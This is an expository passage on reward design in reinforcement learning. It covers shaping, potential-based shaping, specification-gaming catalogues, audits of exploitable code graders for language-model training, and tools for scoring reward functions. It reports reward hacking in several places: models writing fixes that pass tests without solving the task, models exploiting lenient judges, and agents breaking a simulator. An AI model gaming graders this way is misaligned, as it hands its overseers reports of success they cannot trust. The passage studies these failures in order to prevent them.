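In the audited reward functions for driving, many terms reward the car for behavior the designer thinks will help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, rather than for what the trip achieved. This is called shaping, and most designers add these terms to the same formula as the goal.

### Outcomes and hints

A reward term measures an outcome if the designer cares about the quantity itself, and otherwise it hints at a method. To tell which, the designer can imagine two trips with the same arrival time, cost, comfort and damage, and ask whether one is still preferable. Nobody would mind if one car drove 30 cm further from the lane centre, so distance from the lane centre is a hint, whereas fuel use is an outcome because somebody pays for the fuel.

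The distance to the car in front is harder to classify. It matters mostly because a larger gap makes a crash less likely, and a proper crash penalty already covers that. But Knox and colleagues point out that late braking can frighten passengers even if the car was never in danger. For those passengers the gap affects the outcome, although a reward term for their fear would measure that effect more directly.

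Deciding whether a reward term is guidance or part of the goal takes judgment, as smoothness terms show. Knox and colleagues classed one reward as unshaped although it deducts 0.1 points whenever the car's action includes acceleration, a penalty its designers described as a smoothness term. They classed another as shaped because it penalises steering away from straight ahead. Yet acceleration and sharp steering can both be uncomfortable, and a car has to accelerate and steer. A penalty on energy use can also be either guidance or part of the goal. The designer of a walking robot might add one to save the battery, or only because low-energy gaits tend to look natural, and the formula would be the same.

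The distinction matters when terms conflict. A fuel term could discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a collision, but if the weights are right this will almost never happen, because the penalty for a crash is far larger than the penalty for using fuel. The designer would accept any trade the agent makes between two correctly weighted outcomes. A hint has no correct weight in this sense, because the designer would not give up any real outcome for it. An agent that optimises well can therefore collect more reward from the hint while doing worse on the outcomes the designer wants.

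### Shaping in the driving audit

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 driving papers shaped their reward, four did not, and two were arguable. One of the arguable papers rewarded the car for using the right-hand lane when it was free, which some US states require by law. The other penalised distance from the lane centre, but in a low-level controller whose job was to stay in a given lane.

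Some of the 13 are also debatable. For two of them, the example given is a penalty for overlapping the opposite lane, which could count as obeying the law, one of the outcomes Knox and colleagues list. Without those two papers, the count would be 11 of 19. Other hints are harder to defend. One reward penalises the car for having its turn signal on, and another penalises every lane change, even one that moves the car away from an erratic driver.

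Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely.

| What the paper did | Papers, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Separated the shaping from the goal | 0 |
| Gave a guarantee or argument that the shaping was safe | 0 |
| Acknowledged that it used shaping | 2 |
| Discussed the harm shaping could do | 1 |
| Reported the return | 3 |

Because none of the eight separated the two kinds of reward, the three that reported a return could only report the mixture.

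The paper that discussed harm is the one on the racing game. One of its rewards is

r = v(cos α − d)

where v is the car's speed along the track, α the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the middle of the road. At d = 0.5, a car pointing straight ahead has to go twice as fast to earn what it would earn in the middle. Like the centre-line reward for DeepRacer, this keeps the car off the fastest line. According to the paper, "the car will always try to remain in the track center". The researchers also tried a version that starts the penalty only at half the road's width from the middle, which is the edge of the road. That change turns a hint about where to drive into a measure of something they wanted, a car that stays on the road.

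### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

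Klassen (2016) simplifies this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a later paper about it. The example has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. A forward move then earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back earns a net 1 point each time.

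The slides also give a fix, in which the designer assigns each position a number called its potential. The potentials rise towards the goal from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, and the goal itself also has a potential of 9. The extra reward for a move is the change in potential, so a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward earned. The table compares the undiscounted returns.

| Route from the first position | No extra reward | 3 points per forward move | Change in potential |
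|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Forward and back 50 times, then to the goal | −3 | 156 | 6 |

The simple bonus always gives the agent more reward for delaying, whereas a bonus equal to the change in potential adds the same 9 points to every route to the goal, so the shortest route is still the best.

The harm also depends on the discount factor γ. With the simple bonus and γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 points and going forward and back forever about 51, so the bonus does no damage. At γ = 0.999, the direct route is worth about 106 points and the endless loop about 501. Testing the bonus only at 0.99 would therefore not reveal the problem.

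### Why potentials are safe

The general rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Given a potential Φ(s) for every state s, the designer replaces the reward r for a move from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T, discounting each as usual:

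[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything in the middle cancels in this way, and the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the end state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same holds for a run that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The new return is then

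G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change the state it starts in, so every policy loses the same amount. Their ranking therefore stays the same, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This also holds when moves have random results, because the cancellation happens in every possible run and therefore in the average.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out. If the designer in the bicycle example used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99, a trip forward and back would earn 3 points and then lose 3 × 0.99, for a net gain of 0.03. The penalty for moving outweighs that gain here, but the gain might matter in a task with no such penalty.

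A good potential is an estimate of the state's value, V(s). If the estimate were perfect, the shaped reward for each action would on average equal the action's advantage, and the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. On Knox's grid, where each move has a reward of −1, the potential would be minus the distance to the goal. The shaped reward would then be 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. Knox's misaligned version gave a move away −1 instead of −2, which leaves out the extra move needed to undo it.

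Ng and colleagues built potentials from rough estimates of this kind, based on distance or on the number of subgoals completed, and reported that agents learned substantially faster. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, so they estimated the remaining time as the distance divided by 0.8.

They also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other hints can still be harmless, but a designer who uses one needs an argument specific to the task, and none of the eight driving papers gave one.

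### Where the guarantee stops

In the bicycle example, the goal has a potential of 9 instead of zero. This is harmless only because every finished run ends at the goal. If a time limit could end the run at the fourth position, the agent would keep 9 points for nearly arriving, while an agent stopped at the start would keep none. The shaping would then favour policies that finish in a good position over those that do better on the original reward.

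The 2017 CARLA reward from the audit uses changes to measure an outcome. Its opposite-lane term measures the change in the car's overlap with that lane, so it deducts 2 points when the car moves fully into the lane and returns them when the car moves back. Without discounting, a car could spend a minute in the opposite lane and come back with no net penalty. The term is close to harmless as a hint, but it is useless as a measure of illegal driving because its total depends only on where the car ends up.

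Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind potential-based shaping, including that the task is one the theory covers and that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. Most current systems use a neural network, which shares its estimates between states. The shaping rewards still cancel out, so the best policy is the same, but a limited learner may settle on a different policy than it would have without shaping.

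Knox also notes that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner better initial value estimates. Sutton and Barto recommend in their textbook that designers put knowledge about how to act in those estimates, so potential-based shaping follows their advice in substance, even though the designer writes it as reward. Knox lists another method, fading the shaping out during training so that the agent ends up learning from the goal alone.

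### Why designers shape anyway

Designers use hints because current algorithms struggle with sparse rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* notes that sparse rewards are simple to understand and write, but are less common in practice for this reason. The value of a drive, for example, comes mostly at the end, when the car either has or hasn't arrived. After an hour-long drive, the agent has to work out which of many thousands of actions affected the outcome.

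Large projects have met the same problem. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions per hero. Even with γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of such a game would be discounted to about two billionths of its size when valued from the start. The team wanted to maximise the probability of winning but also trained on many other signals, which it reports were important for success. The table shows some of them.

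| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | That hero |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

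The designers also subtracted the opponents' average reward, so only a lead over the other team counts. If every hero gains about 830 more gold than the average opponent, the team earns as much reward as it does for winning.

The designers wanted to encourage killing enemies, but they included a penalty for it because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which other terms already reward generously. Someone who read each weight on its own as a statement of what the designers wanted would wrongly conclude that they wanted to discourage kills.

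Berner and colleagues say that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, whereas under a potential based on current gold, the hero would lose that reward.

The OpenAI Five team says it constructed the reward once, at the start, from its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor tweaks when the game changed. That would make the project an exception to the usual trial and error. But the same paper lists the reward structure among the things the team changed as it experimented and learned, so the first account may be slightly simplified. The shaping matters less here than in the driving papers because the team judged the system by games won, so collecting gold counted only if it helped win games. The system won 99.4% of more than 7,000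 public games. This result doesn't show that the weights were the best ones, since the team did not have the resources to test every detail.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues say that designing and tuning the reward is often the main challenge in training walking robots, and that naive rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. Humanoid rewards often have so many terms that such conflicts are likely. Simple rewards without added guidance can sometimes work if there is enough data, as CaRL's did in simulated driving, but not every project can collect that much.

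### Comparing whole runs

Hints are often necessary, so including them is not in itself a flaw in a reward. A fairer test is whether the full reward ranks whole runs in the same order as the goal does. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* shows that potential-based shaping passes this test when the runs never end and share the same distribution of starting states.

The bicycle example shows why the condition about starting states is necessary. Without shaping, a ride from the first position returns 97 and one from the fourth returns 100. With the change in potential added, the ride from the first position returns 106 and the one from the fourth still returns 100. The order has reversed, though the best move from each position is the same. A researcher who compares average shaped returns should therefore start both agents from the same states.

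Ranking all runs correctly is a stricter requirement than making the right policy optimal. A hint could put two bad runs in the wrong order without changing which policy is best. But learners often don't reach the best policy, and then the order of the mediocre ones determines what the agent does.

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a strategy game by gathering resources, building an army and destroying an opponent. The reward gives 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, plus 4 for each combat unit produced, 1 for each worker produced, resource harvested or valid attack, and 0.2 for each building. The researchers say they picked the weights by hand "with very little tuning". They avoided a much larger reward for winning because large numbers seemed, anecdotally, to make learning worse.

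Suppose one agent wins quickly with 3 combat units, 10 resources and 10 attacks. It scores 10 + 12 + 10 + 10 = 42. Another loses a long game after producing 12 combat units, harvesting 30 resources and making 30 attacks, yet scores −10 + 48 + 30 + 30 = 98. If the extra rewards came instead from changes in a potential based on what the player currently owns, set to zero when the game ends, they would cancel out over the game and leave the win 20 points ahead.

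Designers who write the goal and the shaping separately can plot the return under each during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the goal's return stalls or falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards without getting better at the goal.

Huang and colleagues recorded both shaped return and wins and losses. Agents trained from different random seeds usually ended with almost the same shaped return, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. The researchers had only four seeds per method, but they saw this in almost all their experiments. They also compared two ways of giving orders to the army. One, called Gridnet, earned a much higher shaped return because its agents built more barracks, produced more combat units and harvested more efficiently, but it won only about as often as the other.

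## Exploits that designers did not foresee

An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted, like the bicycle that rode in circles. Researchers often say that designers cannot foresee exploits, meaning that someone who has just written a reward cannot list the unwanted behaviours it will favour. Recognising an exploit is a different skill. Laypeople in Rani and colleagues' study could usually recognise the behaviour a reward would produce, but they chose from a few videos rather than thinking of the behaviour themselves.

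Designers may fail to prevent an exploit because they never thought of the behaviour, because they could not work out that it would earn a high reward, or because they knew about it and accepted the risk. A second reader can point out behaviour that the designer overlooked, and a simulation can calculate the reward when the designer could not. Neither helps much if the designer knowingly accepted the risk.

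In the food-and-water grid, participant P23 anticipated that an agent might exploit the reward by staying at the water, but still submitted a reward function that favours this behaviour in some layouts. The distance to the food determines whether staying earns more reward, and nobody could judge that without a calculation.

### What the catalogues record

The best-known evidence that designers fail to foresee exploits comes from collections of examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a list of about 60 cases, gathered from earlier lists and other researchers. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues think the false assumptions behind exploits mostly concern details that "simply never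 occurred to the designer". This is plausible, but their examples include no record of what each designer had expected.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. Some accounts indicate what the designers had assumed. The table gives the most likely reason for each of five exploits, although the accounts do not address these reasons directly.

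| Task | Reward | What the agents learned to do | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race in a video game | Game score | Circle a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing | Overlooked |
| Battles in StarCraft II | Damage to enemies' health or shields | Let enemy shields regrow, then damage them again | Overlooked |
| Exploring the world of Pokémon Red | Screens unlike earlier ones | Stay near animated water and flowers | Overlooked |
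| Creating practice tasks for a simulated robot | Gap between two agents' scores | Apply stronger forces to one agent than to the other | Hard to work out |
| Winning the dungeon game NetHack | Game score | Kill monsters on the early levels instead of going deeper | Accepted risk |

The researchers who trained the boat-racing agent wrote that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The exploit is easy to work out once someone thinks of the lagoon, where targets reappear and give the agent points for as long as it keeps circling. The agent scored 20% more on average than human players. The StarCraft II exploit did not depend on anything hidden either, since shields regrow under the ordinary rules of the game.

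The robot exploit was much harder to predict. The agent that created the practice tasks seemed to tell the other two agents apart, and the researchers never fully established how.

In NetHack, designers used the score as the reward because agents win too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone. They may not have foreseen this behaviour, but they knew the score was a stand-in for winning. The designers of the racing-game reward in the driving audit also foresaw that their reward would keep the car in the middle of the track.

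The two catalogues show that experts overlook some exploits, including simple ones, but not how often. Nobody has counted how many reward functions researchers had tried, and sixty exploits would be a tenth of 600 but a thousandth of 60,000. The catalogues also favour surprising exploits, because a designer who foresees an exploit usually fixes the reward before training, and nobody tells an anecdote about it. They could therefore look much the same whether designers foresaw 10% of exploits or 90%.

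### Why trial and error leaves subtle exploits

A designer who works by trial and error keeps changing the reward until the trained agent looks right, which removes exploits that are easy to see. Several practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had closed a loophole this way. The exploits that remain appear rarely, look harmless, or are too hard for the learning algorithm to find.

Suppose an exploit appears in a share q of training runs. The chance that a designer sees none of it in n independent runs is

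(1 − q)ⁿ

A designer who watches ten runs has a 0.1% chance of missing an exploit that appears in half of all runs, but a 60% chance of missing one that appears in 5% of them. Extra runs do not help if the designer would not recognise the exploit on sight.

The driving audit fits this account. The designers who explained their process to Knox and colleagues had all tuned the reward until the car's behaviour satisfied them, yet most of the rewards in the audit's crash comparison score crashing higher than staying parked. This fault would be hard to spot by watching a trained car, because a safe arrival scores even higher. The car would crash somewhat too often, which could be mistaken for imperfect learning.

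Shaping can hide a fault in a similar way. Knox and colleagues warn that a hint may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who sees the faster progress has no reason to suspect the loss. The audit's check for learnable loopholes can find only exploits that trained agents already show. Comparing the returns of imagined trips can reveal exploits that no agent has shown yet, but only if someone imagines the right trips.

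This evidence is indirect. The audit covers only finished rewards, so it cannot show how many exploits the designers had removed from earlier drafts. Fixing one exploit can also expose another. After researchers corrected the shield reward in StarCraft II, agents found a way to break the simulator.

A better learner can also find exploits that an earlier one missed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may stay close to the intended behaviour only because it cannot find a more intricate exploit. A reward function that passed every test with a weaker algorithm may therefore fail with a stronger one.

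### Walking rewards that accept hopping

The rewards that come with standard benchmarks may have few exploits left, because many more people have used them than have used a reward from a single paper. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tested this on a small scale. Two of its authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated each clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected).

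The clearest results come from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Its walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and low control effort. Its crawling reward does the same with a low body height and a position inside a tunnel. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward. Raters judged all nine unnatural, and the robots in the published examples flail their limbs.

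The nine policies came from automated methods of writing rewards and had not trained directly on the benchmark's own reward, so the researchers wrote two more policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The fault therefore lies in the reward itself, because its terms, as the paper describes them, do not require the robot to face forwards or take steps.

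The ratings are weak evidence on close cases because there were only two raters, both authors who knew the purpose of the study. On clips that both rated, their scores correlated at 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. But few people would call backward hopping a normal walk, and the raters barely disagreed on HumanoidBench, where 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

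The nine cases show that a high score does not guarantee a normal gait. They do not show that optimizing the reward made the robots move strangely, because almost every policy looked unnatural, whatever its score.

It is also unclear whether the people who wrote these rewards would object to the exploits. Krakovna and colleagues note that an exploit may not matter to someone who only wants to compare learning algorithms. The designers may have overlooked the strange gaits or considered a rough reward good enough for a benchmark.

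A harmful exploit can be harder to see than a strange gait. In a simulated care task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force isn't visible in a video, so a designer who judged these policies by eye could easily approve a dangerous one. Across the care tasks, raters' completion scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark's measure of success, compared with 0.78 for simpler tasks such as opening a drawer.

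### How people write graders for language models

In much of language-model training, the reward comes from a grader, such as a test suite. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on training models to write and repair software. They found three main sources of reward:

- **Checks by running the code.** The grader compiles the program, runs tests on it, or measures how much of the code the tests reach.
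- **Similarity to a reference.** The grader compares the output with a known good answer.
- **A learned judge.** A model scores qualities such as readability or the soundness of the reasoning.

Masud and colleagues recommend running the code whenever possible and using the other sources for secondary goals. Some designers count a judge's score only after the program passes its tests, so that good style cannot make up for a wrong answer.

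A typical grader for a bug-fixing task runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. Anything the tests don't check has no effect on the reward, so a fix can pass them all and still open a security hole.

Most of this work happens inside companies. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published a study for the research group Epoch AI in which they questioned 18 people from AI labs and from startups that build training tasks, nine in conversation and nine in writing. Interviewees consistently named resistance to exploits as the most important mark of a good task. One startup founder said that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking", the usual term for exploiting a grader.

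A faulty grader can waste more money than the lab paid for the task. Interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each one.

The interviews suggest that professionals expect models to exploit faults in a new grader but do not foresee each exploit. They therefore plan several rounds of testing instead of relying on a list of predicted exploits. But Barber and Denain do not report how many interviewees gave each answer or how many rounds a grader needs. Some interviewees also sell training tasks, so they have a commercial interest in saying that good ones are hard to make.

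Accounts of recent training runs agree with the interviews. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its tasks were audited before training, but that "the real test came during training". During the run, the team made 305 fixes in 114 collections of tasks. Some tasks had leaked the answer, but others were missing instructions or programs they needed, so not every fix closed an exploit. The paper does not say how many faults the first audit caught, so that audit's success rate is unknown.

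*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a dedicated AI agent to search tasks for weaknesses before training, and continuing to audit throughout the run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that exploits and loopholes had begun to outpace people's ability to filter or fix them.

### How often graders are wrong

NIST, the US standards agency, treats an unintended solution as a problem for an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This standard covers accidental errors that the grader accepts, so auditors can measure how often graders pass wrong work without guessing whether the errors were deliberate.

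One way to find unforeseen exploits is to attack the grader on purpose. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. A language model tried to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan compared each fix's behaviour with that of the reference fix on a range of inputs. With an older model as the attacker, a fix that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests in 22.4% of the tasks. With a newer model, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

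The tests had not changed, so the number of exploits a designer must foresee depends on who is looking for them. The newer model's results overstate the harm, because a fix can differ from the reference in ways that don't matter. On 21.8% of tasks, the difference appeared on an input that the problem description mentions.

Deliberate attacks show which exploits are possible but not whether they happen in ordinary training, so Rajan also checked solutions that had passed their tests and that other researchers had used or released as training data. Several audits have checked benchmark results in the same way. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes one of them, PatchDiff, which reran passing fixes with a broader set of tests. *TestJack* (2026) introduced a system that writes new tests for requirements a solution may violate. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) includes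 a check of fixes for programming contest problems.

| Audit | Passing work checked | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *TestJack*, as Rajan reports | 4,487 attempts on five benchmarks | 34.4% |
| PatchDiff | 877 fixes on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% |
| Rajan | 873 solutions from one training set | 6.9% |
| Rajan | 485 solutions from a second training set | 5.4% |
| Rajan | 384 rewarded attempts from a third set | 2.3% |
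| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 fixes for contest problems | 1.9% |

The auditors used different definitions of "wrong", so their figures are not directly comparable. In Rajan's first training set, 60.7% of the solutions behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the description mentions. A language model then classified 6.9% as real errors. The share ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how its classifications are combined with those of a second model. No person checked these classifications.

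People also find such cases hard to judge. PatchDiff used automatically generated tests to flag 260 of the 877 fixes as suspicious. In a sample of 77 of these, human reviewers judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51. The share of wrong fixes in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

The contest problems had the lowest error rate, probably because organisers write contest tests specifically to catch wrong programs. Rajan also found that an AI agent that tried to cheat the graders on a set of 61 scientific tasks failed on all of them. Designers can evidently write tests that resist exploits for at least some kinds of task.

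Graders also reject correct work. Rajan reports that OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% rejected correct solutions. The share is probably lower across the whole benchmark, since these tasks were hard. Sometimes the cause is a program that misreads the test log. In another audit, correcting such a program changed the recorded result for 79 fixes on the same benchmark.

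A test suite can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones when its designer has not anticipated all the ways a program can be wrong or right. Tightening the tests to catch more wrong programs can make them reject more correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference fix.

### Predicting exploits before training

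No published study seems to have asked designers before training how agents would exploit a reward, and then compared their predictions with what the agents did. The closest evidence comes from researchers who deliberately built exploitable graders or used measurements to predict exploits.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Each problem had a grader with a known weakness and a secure grader for comparison. The researchers expected models to discover the planted exploits during training, but the models learned them very slowly or not at all unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits came from unplanned gaps in the weaker graders, which passed honest programs that had bugs. The researchers tested only a few models, and later versions of the problems had fewer of these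 gaps.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which exploit a model would learn first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, and the researchers studied 14 known kinds. For each kind they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

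exposure = N × p × f

The exposure of a given kind of answer is N × p × f, where N is the number of answers the model gives per step, p is the share of them that are of this kind, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If the model gives 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that makes up 0.5% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The model should learn the first kind sooner, although the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

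In the main experiment, models learned an exploit in 12 runs, and the kind with the highest exposure appeared first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which kind would appear first in only six. In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training and were right in nine.

The method works only for exploits that somebody has already listed. The worthless answers were also so rare at first, 19 in nearly 175,000, that the model learned none of them until the researchers added examples to its earlier training. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in some runs another with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it.

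Deng and colleagues predicted when an exploit would take over, meaning when at least half of a model's attempts would use it. They fitted a simulation to ten training runs of a small model and applied it to eight new set-ups with a larger model. The typical error was 11%, about half that of an estimate based on five real runs of each new set-up. They also found that a model that exploits more often at the start does not always reach this point sooner, because the order of the problems and the learning rate also matter. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, which concerns the order of exploits within one run, not the timing across set-ups.

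Both studies suggest that designers could predict more about exploits than they usually do. Once designers have listed a possible exploit, they can tell from a few measurements whether and roughly when a model will learn it, but neither study tests whether people can identify the exploits to list.

An experiment could test this. Each participant would write a reward, list the unwanted behaviours it might favour, estimate the probability of each, and say which risks they would accept. Researchers would then train agents on these rewards with several algorithms, including stronger ones than the participants normally use. Raters who had not seen the lists would describe any exploits, and the main result would be the share of exploits that participants had listed. The instructions for TestJack could serve as a template, since they ask a language model to list plausible wrong programs that could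 pass a test suite and rate its confidence in each.

The same experiment could help show why a designer failed to prevent an exploit. Before revealing the results, researchers would show each designer a mixture of real exploits and invented behaviours, and ask which would earn more reward than the intended behaviour. A designer who had not listed an exploit but now judged it correctly had probably overlooked it, while one who judged it wrongly could not work out that it would earn more reward. A designer who had listed the exploit but left the reward unchanged would be counted as having accepted the risk.

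The food-and-water grid would be an easy place to start, because value iteration finds the best policy for any reward without training. But it offers few exploits, so people would probably do better there than on a realistic task. The study would also have to be larger than most in this field. If 60 designers took part and a third of their rewards led to one exploit each, there would be only 20 exploits to score, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

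## Aids for designers, and language models as designers

Testing an aid for reward designers can also help show why rewards go wrong. If people choose better rewards when a computer adds up the returns for them, adding up returns was probably part of their difficulty. Language models that write rewards provide a similar test, because any fault they share with people can't be due to boredom or a one-hour session.

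### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025. It measures how closely a person's ranking of some runs matches a ranking of the same runs by their return under a candidate reward. Designers can compute it without training an agent or writing down the true goal.

The formula adapts Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to allow for ties:

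TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The paper illustrates this with a safe drive, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

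| Option | Return | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked car | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs, and both rankings order five of them the same way, differing only on the gamble and the parked car. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

If the person had never considered the gamble and had compared only the other three options, the reward would have received a perfect score of 1, even though it favours driving with a one in ten chance of a crash. The score depends on which runs people compare, so it cannot reveal an exploit that appears in none of them. The researchers suggest choosing visibly different runs, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. On the food-and-water grid, scores based on 12 runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

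### Choosing between two rewards

The researchers tested the coefficient on that grid with 11 practitioners, who had all done reinforcement learning research. Participants watched 12 runs that a "domain expert" had ranked, then tried to pick the reward function in each pair that fitted the expert's preferences. Many of the reward functions came from Booth and colleagues' sessions. Each participant worked with three levels of help.

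| Help | Better reward chosen | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient for each | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The paper reports 41% more success and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload with the coefficient. Without it, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also worked faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

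Even without the coefficient, participants could have worked out the answer from the rewards, the runs and the expert's ranking. One participant pointed this out, but added that doing it on paper could be "very hard and time-consuming". Participants mainly lacked the calculation, not knowledge of the goal. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that few experts mentioned how rewards add up. Still, three participants chose correctly every time without help.

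The study provides less evidence on whether the coefficient improves people's judgment, because the expert's ranking came from the same task metric that the researchers used to decide which reward was better. Participants could do well just by picking the reward with the higher coefficient. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and gaps, which would make the coefficient a less reliable guide.

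### Tuning eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners with advanced degrees set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. They first watched 15 pairs of clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever a participant changed a weight, the notebook updated the return of every clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient, and five did not. The researchers trained agents only after the session, then measured how often each final reward led to a landing on the pad.

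Success averaged 63% with the coefficient and 20% without it. The six results with the coefficient were 100%, 100%, 99.2%, 60%, 16.8% and 0%. The 20% average comes from one participant, whose reward succeeded 99.2% of the time; the other four participants' rewards never succeeded.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Four of the six rewards written with the coefficient succeeded more than half the time, compared with one of the five written without it. If the coefficient had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would occur about 18% of the time. The result is encouraging, but one more success among the unaided participants would have weakened it considerably.

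The aid also gave participants little new information. Unaided participants could see both returns in every pair, so they could have counted the agreements themselves. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of pairs that agree, minus 1. If the aid did help, it did so by giving people a running total that showed whether their last change was an improvement. Those who had it reported about 30% less workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. Individual participants made between 5 and 89 adjustments.

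The table compares the reward weights two participants submitted and shows what the coefficient can miss. The first four terms measure changes from one step to the next, the engine terms apply at every step when the engine fires, and the last two apply once.

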